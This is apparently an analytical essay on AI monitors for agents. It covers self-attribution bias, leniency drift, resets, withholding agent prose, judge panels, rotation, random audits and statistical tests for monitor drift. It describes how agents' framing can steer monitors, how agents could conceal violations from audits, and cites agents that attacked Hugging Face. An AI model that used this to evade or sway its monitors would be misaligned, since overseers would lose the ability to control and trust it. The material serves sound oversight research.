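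Where the work appears in a conversation may matter more than a label. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models from three families to rate actions such as code changes and forwarding confidential emails. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new context as part of the user's message. In the other conditions, the model rated the action right after producing it, either in the same response or when the user asked in the next message.

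When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new context, it scored a randomly chosen working piece above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. That figure fell to 92% when the rating came in the next message and to 89% when it came in the same response as the code. With the bell curves used earlier, d′ falls from about 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7. Scores rose more for broken code than for working code, so GPT-5 became worse at telling the two apart as well as more lenient.

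Some individual changes were extreme. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. In one of the coding tests, the format made a monitor five times as likely to approve code written under the influence of a malicious instruction. Letting the models reason more didn't reliably help.

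Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of 10. The conversation format alone didn't explain the effect either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the same formats, with the code presented as its own, it still separated good code from bad 99% of the time. The bias was usually strongest when the model really was the author, which suggests that it somehow recognizes its own work. A developer who tests a monitor only on examples from other models could easily miss this bias.

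Khullar and colleagues point out that the results resemble collusion even though these models probably weren't scheming. There was no partner whose past conduct could matter, and moving the action to a new context avoided the problem. Developers may still be tempted to have the agent judge its own actions, because reusing its context is cheaper. The experiments used short exchanges, so they don't show whether the bias grows as a model's own actions fill more of the context.

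## Resets, restricted inputs and mixed panels

The models that Khullar and colleagues tested judged their own actions more accurately in a new context. Software can reset a monitor to a new context at any time by deleting what it has accumulated, such as the agent's earlier text, old scores and running notes. The next judgment then starts from the monitor's original instructions, so premise 1, that something persists between judgments, no longer holds for the deleted material.

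How much a reset helps depends on how quickly leniency builds up. In the accumulation model, each round adds a push of b and preserves a share a of the existing shift. After k rounds without a reset, the shift is

s(k) = b(1 − aᵏ)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.02, the shift levels off at 0.40 without resets. Resetting the monitor every ten rounds keeps the shift from exceeding 0.16. The example monitor initially catches 69% of bad cases. With resets, that rate never falls below 63%, whereas without them it would fall to 54%.

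The same reset schedule barely reduces a shift that happens quickly. The table gives the largest shift that each of two monitors reaches between resets. Without resets, both monitors' shifts would level off at 0.40.

| Reset every | Slow build-up (a = 0.95, b = 0.02) | Fast build-up (a = 0.5, b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 5 rounds | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 10 rounds | 0.16 | 0.40 |
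| 20 rounds | 0.26 | 0.40 |

Several of the shifts researchers have measured were fast. In Temkit's experiment, 50 earlier questions moved the judges no further than five did, and in the anchoring experiment a single old score was enough to shift a judgment. To prevent shifts this fast, the operator would have to reset the monitor for every case. The essay judge that Pan and colleagues tested came closer to a slow shift, because its scores became more inflated when it could see more rounds.

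The clearest evidence that resets work comes from Cahyono's pairs of agents, which stopped accepting unverified work once the reward ended and both agents lost their memory. Deleting only part of the record often failed. A monitor that loses its context but keeps a summary of it may therefore stay lenient. Clearing the context also doesn't undo retrained weights or adjusted thresholds, so the operator has to restore those separately, from a saved copy of the weights and a written record of the original threshold.

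A reset doesn't protect a monitor from framing within a single case. An agent's misleading description of a command can sway a monitor that has never seen the agent before.

### The cost of forgetting

Resets also delete the history a monitor needs to recognize a slow pattern. Suppose an agent takes twenty steps, and the steps of a harmful plan look only slightly more suspicious than ordinary ones, with a d′ of 0.3. If each step provides independent evidence, a monitor that adds up the evidence from all twenty has a d′ of 0.3 × √20, or about 1.3. The table shows how many harmful plans the monitor would catch if the operator tolerated a false alarm on 7% of harmless sequences.

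| How the monitor reads the twenty steps | Harmful plans caught |
|---|---|
| One at a time | 15% |
| In two blocks of ten | 34% |
| All together | 44% |

In this example, a reset after every ten steps reduces catches by about a quarter, and a reset after every step reduces them by two thirds. The real losses are probably smaller, because no language model adds up evidence perfectly and some monitors overlook more in long transcripts.

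An operator can avoid this choice by using two judges. A live monitor with a short memory blocks dangerous actions as they come up, and a second judge with a fresh context reads the whole record afterwards. The second judge shouldn't see the live monitor's scores or notes, which might anchor it. In the chat-based exam, the model that had graded turn by turn gave lower grades when it read the finished transcripts, which suggests that a fresh reading can make a large difference.

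The second reading comes too late to stop an irreversible action, though it can still lead the operator to suspend the agent or review its other sessions. The second judge doesn't inherit the live monitor's accumulated leniency, but it is still exposed to the agent's framing because the record contains everything the agent wrote. Geng and colleagues found that reading a long text can be enough to shift a model's views.

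It can also be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the independent evaluator METR investigated OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board. METR spent roughly $400,000 on using AI to read them, or about $300 per transcript ignoring the message board. The investigators still had doubts about how far they could rely on the AI readers. A routine second reading should cost much less, because it would check each record for fewer things than an investigation does, but many operators would probably still read only a sample.

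### Withholding the agent's prose

The operator can also keep the agent's text away from the monitor. This weakens premise 2, that the monitored model's output reaches whatever persists. Unlike a reset, it also works within a single case.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a monitor replaces command-by-command approval, is the best-documented example. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the monitor so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

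The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary commands and missed 17% of real cases of overreach. In a further test, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere. Its inputs were already restricted in all of these measurements, so the published error rates don't show what the restriction contributes.

Anthropic's comparisons with other designs are more informative. When the monitor also received the agent's messages and the commands' results, it did worse on the cases of overreach. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. Either could explain the result. The comparison also doesn't show whether the messages or the results made the monitor worse, because both were added together. A version that saw only the commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions, but Anthropic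 rejected it because it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic didn't publish error rates for these variants, and the test set was small.

The monitor's steady block rate in long sessions is consistent with the restriction preventing drift. But nobody has published the same measurement for a monitor that reads the agent's prose, so the rate might have stayed steady without the restriction. The restriction also does not remove all carryover. In some of the misses that Anthropic examined, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the monitor treated that as consent to the new one.

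### What the monitor then cannot know

The earlier backup example shows what an operator loses by withholding the agents' prose from the monitor. Out of 100 deletions, 20 are harmful. Agents mention a backup before 64 of the harmless ones and 6 of the harmful ones. Suppose the monitor blocks any deletion that it rates at least 15% likely to be harmful.

| What the monitor reads | Harmful deletions allowed | Harmless deletions blocked |
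|---|---|---|
| The agent's prose, with mentions as informative as the monitor assumes | 6 | 16 |
| No prose | 0 | 80 |
| The agent's prose, after agents have learned to mention a backup every time | 20 | 0 |

Without the prose, the monitor considers every deletion 20% likely to be harmful and blocks them all. With the prose, it does well until agents learn what it likes to read, and then it allows everything. Withholding the prose makes the monitor less useful but protects it from this kind of selection. (With a blocking threshold above 20%, a monitor without the prose would allow all 100 deletions, so the restriction doesn't always make a monitor stricter.)

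Anthropic accepts some drawbacks of this kind. If a user never mentioned job "abc123" and the agent tries to cancel it, the monitor can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list of jobs or made it up. In another example, from Anthropic's documentation for auto mode, an agent may run a command to check whether a code repository is public. The monitor receives the command but not its output. It treats the repository as private unless the repository's host and name suggest otherwise or the monitor's input includes other evidence, such as a message from the user.

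A better solution is to get the facts from a source that the agent doesn't write. According to Anthropic's August announcement, the monitor now sees the state of the repository before it judges a command that could discard unsaved work. Anthropic made changes like this in response to Apollo Research's attacks. On attacks that Apollo had withheld, the improved monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. In the backup example, the software could check whether the backup exists and give the monitor the result.

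The same principle applies to the monitor's rules. Users and organizations can add exceptions in their own settings, but the monitor ignores any in the project's settings files, because whoever supplied the project's code could have written them.

This solution works only for facts that software can check. An agent's reasons for an action are harder to verify, and its chain of thought may be the only evidence of a bad intention. Anthropic regards chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary. One monitor can read the reasoning while a second decides whether to block the action without seeing that reasoning, so the second is unaffected if the agent's prose makes the first more lenient.

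### Adding more judges

A panel of judges is supposed to weaken premise 3 (that the agent's text changes the verdict), because text that sways one judge may not sway the others. How well this works depends on how similar the judges are.

Suppose each of n judges gives a score equal to the true score plus an error. Each error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the average score is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ², divided by n²:

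[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²]/n² = σ²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If the judges' errors are independent, averaging five judges reduces the error variance to 20% of a single judge's. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.6, averaging reduces it only to 68%, and the typical error shrinks by less than a fifth. Even an infinite panel would have 60% of a single judge's variance.

Variance measures only how much the errors scatter. If an agent's prose lowers every judge's suspicion score by 5 points, the average falls by 5 points, however many judges there are. If it lowers only one of five judges' scores by 5 points, the average falls by 1 point. A panel therefore protects against steering only to the extent that its members respond differently to the same text.

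*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured r for models from seven families and found an average of 0.39. The number of effective votes is σ² divided by the variance of the average, which the formula above gives. This equals n/(1 + (n − 1)r), or about 2.2 for nine judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6.

The table compares the panel's majority verdict with that of its best single member. In the first two tasks, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the other two, they chose between two options.

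| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 92.7% | 95.5% |

This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because an operator needs labelled cases to identify the best judge. Without them, using a panel avoids the risk of picking the worst judge. But agreement within the panel was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looked. When all nine judges agreed on an answer in the first task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

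Picking judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.39 across families and 0.44 within a family. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. A panel of the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.9 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

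Some of these shared errors may be defensible minority readings, because many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes.

A more radical way to get variety is to use a different kind of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges assessed essays, chatbot replies and other material against 5,003 individual criteria that people had also judged. On the most confident errors of Jev, one of the decision models, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. On those of Perplexity's Decider, the other decision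 model, 86.5% did, compared with 48%.

They also simulated a system that keeps the decision model's confident verdicts and sends the uncertain ones to an LLM judge. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, it was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. The human labels may again exaggerate the overlap, because the judges might have shared a reading of the criteria that the human raters didn't. The Decider is also less different from the LLM judges than it seems, since its developer built it from an ordinary language model.

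### Shared errors and shared shifts

Both studies measured mistakes on fixed cases, but steering a panel depends on whether its judges shift together. Two judges with similar blind spots might respond differently to flattery or an old score. In Suttle and Lillis's test, a one-sided reply changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's decisions more than five times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In the anchoring experiment, the judges all shifted in the same direction, but by different amounts. A panel of all eight would have moved by about −0.25 points, much less than its most sensitive member but much more than its least sensitive one.

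When a panel averages its judges' scores, the other judges outweigh the resistant ones. An operator could instead let any one judge block an action, so an agent would have to sway all of them to get it through. With two independent copies of the example monitor, this rule raises the catch rate from 69% to 90% but nearly doubles the false alarm rate, from 7% to 13%. If the judges' errors are correlated, both rates rise by less. The extra false alarms would add to the pressure on the operator to relax the rule.

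### Rotating monitors and auditors

Instead of running several monitors at once, an operator could use them in turn. Many countries similarly rotate company auditors after a fixed period, in case they become too trusting. The European Union requires large listed companies, banks and insurers to change the partner in charge of the audit after at most seven years and the whole audit firm after ten, with some extensions. The United States requires only a new partner, every five years.

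Supporters of auditor rotation expect a new auditor to notice problems that the previous one had stopped seeing. Opponents argue that a new auditor knows the client less well and so may miss errors that an experienced one would have caught. After decades of rotation, the evidence is split almost evenly. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, counted 43 studies with positive results, 41 with negative ones, 33 neutral and 11 mixed. Most of the studies of firm rotation come from countries that have never required it, and many of them use the length of an auditor's service as a proxy for rotation.

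Better data haven't settled the question. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?* (Federsel, 2024) examined 6,103 annual reports from 29 European countries, in which auditors must list the matters that needed most of their attention. These lists changed considerably when a company got a new audit firm, but hardly at all when it got a new partner from the same firm. But in a country that requires both kinds of rotation, Pettinicchio and co-authors (2021) found that a new partner appeared to improve audit quality and a new firm added nothing.

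The two results are compatible, because Federsel measured what auditors looked at, and looking at different things doesn't necessarily make an audit better. But in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied American data from 2008 to 2014 and found little benefit from a new partner, and no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed. If that is typical, the slow decline that rotation is meant to prevent may be rare, at least among accountants who know that a successor will check their work.

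Resetting an AI monitor is roughly like bringing in a new partner from the same firm, and switching to another developer's model is roughly like hiring a new firm. A reset monitor resembles its predecessor more closely than a new partner would, because it has the same weights, so it loses all its accumulated familiarity but keeps its blind spots. Switching to another developer's model should replace some of those blind spots, although the correlations between model families suggest that many would remain.

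Rotation could also weaken premise 5, that something selects for output that makes the monitor lenient. An agent trained against one monitor's verdicts can adapt to that monitor's quirks. If the monitor changes every few weeks, only adaptations that work on every monitor will last. But different models apply different standards, so the same action might pass one month and fail the next.

Some drawbacks of auditor rotation depend on human motives. *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon*, a EUTRUST summary of research on Italian audits, reports that audit quality was lower when a partner was due to spend only a short time with a client, apparently because the partner had less reason to learn about the business. A language model presumably wouldn't reduce its effort for this reason, but replacing an AI monitor would still lose what it had learned. Giving the new monitor the old one's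 notes would preserve that knowledge but might also pass on the old monitor's leniency. A safer handover would include only facts that someone can check, such as which servers the company owns.

### Auditing at random

If second readings are too expensive for every session, the operator has to choose which ones to read. A random choice has the advantage that an agent can't behave well only when it expects a check. According to a standard argument in economics, a violation doesn't pay if

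p × q × F > g

where p is the chance of an audit, q is the chance that an audit finds the violation, F is the penalty and g is the gain. If the gain is 5 points, the penalty is 10 and an audit always finds the violation, the operator has to audit more than half of all sessions. With a penalty of 1,000 points, anything over one session in 200 is enough. For an AI agent, the points could be rewards in training or a score that it has instructions to maximize, so the developer can make the penalty as large as it likes.

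Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, worked out when this reasoning holds for an agent that can hide what it did. In their model, rare audits deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts at concealment, the agent can't find out beforehand whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. If an agent can easily erase the evidence, q falls to zero and no penalty is large enough to deter it. The operator then has to protect the records better, make concealment harder, or reduce the gain from a violation, for instance by giving the agent some credit for stopping when it can't finish a task legitimately.

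In this model, more auditing deters some agents, but those that still break the rules put more effort into hiding it, so audits can detect a smaller share of the remaining violations. An operator who saw fewer violations in the audits could then mistake better concealment for better behavior. These results are theoretical and assume an agent that understands the audit scheme and calculates how to respond.

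The prospect of an audit won't deter an agent that steers its monitor unintentionally, because the agent isn't weighing the risk. Audits can still remove the selection behind premise 5 if the developer rewards or keeps agents according to the audit results as well as the live monitor's approvals. By the same inequality, if audits cover 1% of sessions, the penalty for an undeserved approval found in an audit has to be more than 100 times the reward for that approval, or training will still favor output that makes the live monitor lenient.

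## Measuring whether a monitor's standard has moved

A monitor's flag rate can fall because the agent has improved or because the monitor has become more lenient. Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are harmful, and its monitor, like the example monitor, catches 69% of those and wrongly flags 7% of the rest. It flags about 13% of all actions. If it flags only 7% a year later, the agent may have improved so much that only 0.6% of its actions are harmful. Or the agent may be no better than before, and the monitor may have become so lenient (c = 1) that it misses half of the harmful actions.

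Real data can also leave it unclear whether reviewers became more lenient or the work improved. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 28% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, and wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because approval rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date. But developers updated the agents during the study period and the study didn't measure code quality, so better code could also explain the additional approvals and fewer comments.

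### Reference items with human labels

An operator can separate the two explanations with reference items, which the agent can't change. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) built such a system for companies that use an LLM judge to score a product's output, where a falling score may mean that the product got worse or that the judge changed.

1. Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside 200 items that people have already rated. The judge scores them all, and the average gap between its scores and the human ratings becomes the baseline.
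2. During monitoring, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen reference item for every five positions in the stream of work.
3. One statistical test looks for a fall in the product's scores. A separate test looks for a change in the gap on the reference items, in either direction.
4. If the product test raises an alarm first, the software waits, for example for another 300 positions, before it blames the product. If the reference test also raises an alarm in that time, the software blames the judge.

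The judge doesn't have to agree with the human raters. If it starts out scoring 0.05 points higher than they do, the baseline includes that gap, and only a later change in the gap counts as a shift in the judge's standard. The reference items and their human ratings stay fixed, so a decline in the product's quality can't change the gap.

For an AI monitor, the first test would track the flag rate, and the reference items would be labelled actions. The operator should test the monitor on harmful and harmless items separately, to get both a catch rate and a false alarm rate.

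### Testing by betting

An ordinary significance test with a 5% false alarm rate keeps that rate only if the researcher looks once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Looking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result produces many more false alarms. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. An operator who checks a monitor repeatedly over a year has the same problem.

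Li's tests avoid it by treating evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each reference item that the gap has moved away from the baseline:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × deviation)

The deviation is how far the latest gap lies from the baseline, in the direction of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, deviations average zero and the gambler can't expect to make money. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) gives two conditions for this kind of test to be valid. The gambler has to choose each stake before seeing the result, and the stake has to be small enough that wealth can't fall below zero.

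Suppose the stake is always 0.5 and the judge becomes more lenient, producing a steady deviation of 0.2. Each item then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1. After 32 items the wealth is about 21, which passes an alarm level of 20.

The operator can check the wealth after every item without causing extra false alarms. If nothing has changed, the game is fair, so a gambler who starts with 1 unit can't end up with more than 1 on average, whenever they choose to stop. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were 10%, a gambler who stopped there would average at least 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, which is impossible. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however long the game lasts. This result is known as Ville's inequality.

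Li compared the betting test with a common alternative, which repeats an ordinary test on the most recent items whenever a new one arrives. In runs where nothing changed, the repeated test raised a false alarm 75% of the time, compared with 3% for the betting test.

A long period in which the judge stays stable can reduce the gambler's wealth and delay detection of a later shift. If the deviations alternate between 0.2 and −0.2, a gambler with a fixed stake of 0.5 loses 1% of their wealth every two items. After 1,000 items they have less than 0.01 units left, and a steady deviation of 0.2 would then take 85 items to detect instead of 32. Li's test reduces this loss by basing each stake on earlier gaps, so the stakes stay small while nothing seems to be changing.

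Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, offer another solution, which is to start a new bet at every item and track the most successful one. This changes the guarantee, because a false alarm would eventually come, but with an alarm level of 1,000 it would take at least 1,000 items on average. In the same example, the test would detect the deviation within 73 items of its start, whenever it began.

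### How many items detection takes

Li tested the system in simulations using chatbot answers and summaries, with 60 runs per condition. The table shows the results when only the judge changed.

| Change to the judge | Material | Runs that blamed the judge | Runs that blamed the product | Reference scores needed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial drop of 0.25 | Answers | 60 | 0 | 24 |
| | Summaries | 55 | 5 | 28 |
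| Different model, slightly more lenient | Answers | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| | Summaries | 50 | 0 | 111 |
| Stricter prompt | Answers | 57 | 3 | 74 |
| | Summaries | 60 | 0 | 41 |

(Li reports delays in stream positions, and one position in five has a reference item, so the last column divides those delays by five. The waiting period was 50 positions for the artificial drop and 300 for the stricter prompt.)

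The different model is the most relevant case for gradual leniency because it raised most average scores by less than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system never attributed this change to the product, partly because its product test checks only for falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them. An operator worried about a lenient monitor would need a test that detects a falling flag rate.

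Yes-or-no verdicts contain less information than scores, so small shifts take longer to detect. With an alarm level of 20 and the best possible stakes, a test would need roughly 38 harmful reference items to detect a fall in the catch rate from 69% to 50%. Detecting a fall to 63% would take about 350 items.

Attribution failed when the judge rescored too few reference items. With 50 items, one rescored every 20 positions, the system attributed the artificial drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on answers and 58 of 60 on summaries. The product test relies on the same changed judge, and it accumulated evidence faster than the reference test. A short wait caused similar mistakes even with 200 items. After the switch to the stricter prompt, the system attributed the change in scores to the product in 29 of 120 runs on answers, half of which also included a real fall in quality, when it waited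 50 positions. Waiting 300 positions reduced this to 10.

When both alarms go off in time, the system reports only that the judge has changed. This is sensible because the product alarm is no longer trustworthy, but the product may still have a problem. Likewise, evidence that a monitor has become more lenient doesn't rule out a change in the agent's conduct. The agent may have become worse at the same time, which could keep the flag rate steady if the two changes offset each other.

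### When a new judge ranks cases differently

Replacing a monitor's underlying model is the most obvious source of drift. An operator can correct for it by adjusting the threshold only if the new model ranks cases in the same order as the old one. Suppose the old monitor scored a file deletion at 75 and a data upload at 65, with a threshold of 70, so it blocked only the deletion. The new monitor scores the deletion at 60 and the upload at 68. Any threshold low enough to block the deletion now also blocks the upload, so the operator can't restore the old verdicts by moving the threshold.

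*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found changes like this in three pairs of successive models. Each model scored the same research proposals, and the researchers compared the old and new versions' top 30%. Some picks change even when the same version scores the proposals twice, so the last column shows the turnover beyond that.

| Replacement | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Top picks that changed | Beyond repeat scoring (points) |
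|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 39% | 35 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 |

Gemma's average barely changed because two large shifts partly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so a single correction can't fix both shifts. For Qwen and Gemma, even a correction fitted to all 220 proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed. A test like Li's, which tracks the average gap, could also miss a change like Gemma's.

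Mistral had a different problem. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments about each one. Someone who read only the comments might have thought the judge was working normally.

Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on a small set of reference items, using about 200 calls. If its scores hardly vary across the items, the operator shouldn't use it. If it ranks the items differently from the old judge, the operator should rescore old cases or keep the old judge. If it is only harsher or more lenient, a correction may be enough. They later tried this on a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and the results called for a correction. The two versions disagreed on 12.5% of accept-or-reject decisions for the reference items but on 33% for a larger set of proposals, and the correction reduced the 33% only to 19%. Reference items can therefore understate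 a change if they don't resemble the monitor's ordinary cases.

### Reference items inside a live session

Li's system sends reference items to the judge in separate calls. This can reveal a change in the model or prompt, but not drift that exists only in the context of a live session. If a monitor has read an agent's output all day, a separate call reaches a fresh copy that has read none of it. That copy may judge the reference items as a fresh copy would have that morning, even if the live monitor has become more lenient.

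To detect this kind of drift, the software has to copy the live session, including the monitor's context, notes and stored verdicts. It then presents a reference item to the copy as the agent's next action, records the verdict and deletes the copy. Each item needs its own copy, because otherwise one item could affect the verdict on the next. The live monitor never receives the items, so the test doesn't affect it.

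Comparing these verdicts with a fresh copy's helps to locate the change.

| Fresh copy | Copy of the session | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The agent's conduct, or a change that the items don't cover |
| Unchanged | More lenient | Something in the session |
| More lenient | More lenient by the same amount | The model, its instructions or its threshold |

This could be expensive. If the session contains 200,000 tokens, judging 350 items means processing 70 million tokens, unless the software can reuse earlier computation. The items also have to resemble actions this agent might take, because a monitor that has become lenient only about the agent's database requests won't show it when judging an unrelated email.

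A lenient session copy shows that the earlier session affected the monitor's judgments, but not that the agent's output made it more lenient. The monitor may have responded to the length of the session, to a long run of "allow" verdicts, or to a clean record that justifies some trust. A single real session can't separate these causes.

### A direct test of gradual steering

An experiment could separate them by giving the same cases to copies of one monitor with different histories. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) used part of this design in a game where checking a teammate's work costs a coin and trusting a wrong answer can be fatal. Chen compared each model with a version that remembered nothing from earlier games. With a teammate that was always right, four of six models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks than their memoryless versions. History can therefore greatly reduce scrutiny,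 but in this case the teammate's record justified the trust. Checking less often also isn't the same as requiring more evidence before rejecting something.

An experiment on steering needs three conditions: no history, a neutral history, and a steering history of the same length as the neutral one. A fresh copy of the monitor isn't a sufficient control by itself, because verdicts can also shift without steering. Temkit found that even a balanced history, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, moved verdicts by about 10 percentage points. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that long sessions alone can ruin some monitors' accuracy.

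The two histories should differ only in the agent's wording. They should contain the same actions, facts and recorded verdicts, so that neither gives the monitor more reason to trust the agent. For each action, the agent could write several equally long explanations that state the same facts, and a separate copy of the monitor could rate how suspicious each one is. The experimenter would put the least suspicious explanation in the steering history and a randomly chosen one in the neutral history. This would imitate the selection in premise 5 without requiring any intent from the agent.

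After each history, separate copies of the monitor would judge the same harmful and harmless test cases, with no persuasive text in the cases themselves. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| History | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.50 |
| Neutral | 63% | 5% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Steering | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1.00 |

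Here the neutral history raises c by 0.17, and the wording the agent selected raises it by another 0.33. Only the second increase is evidence that the agent's wording steered the monitor.

The experiment would need many separate histories, because a monitor's leniency may vary between sessions, as it did between batches in Li and Ding's experiment. If monitors vary as much as the two steadier judges did there, reliably detecting a 6-point difference in catch rate would require roughly 110 sessions per condition, however many test cases each session includes. Pairing each steering history with a neutral one built from the same actions should reduce that number.

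The experimenter would test the monitor after different numbers of rounds to find out whether the shift accumulates. The tests would run to fifty rounds or more, since ten were too few in the earlier accumulation example. Adding neutral rounds after the steering ones would show how quickly the shift fades. In a second version, the monitor would make its own decisions throughout, and the agent would choose its wording in response. A lenient verdict could then affect later ones, which can't happen when the history is scripted.
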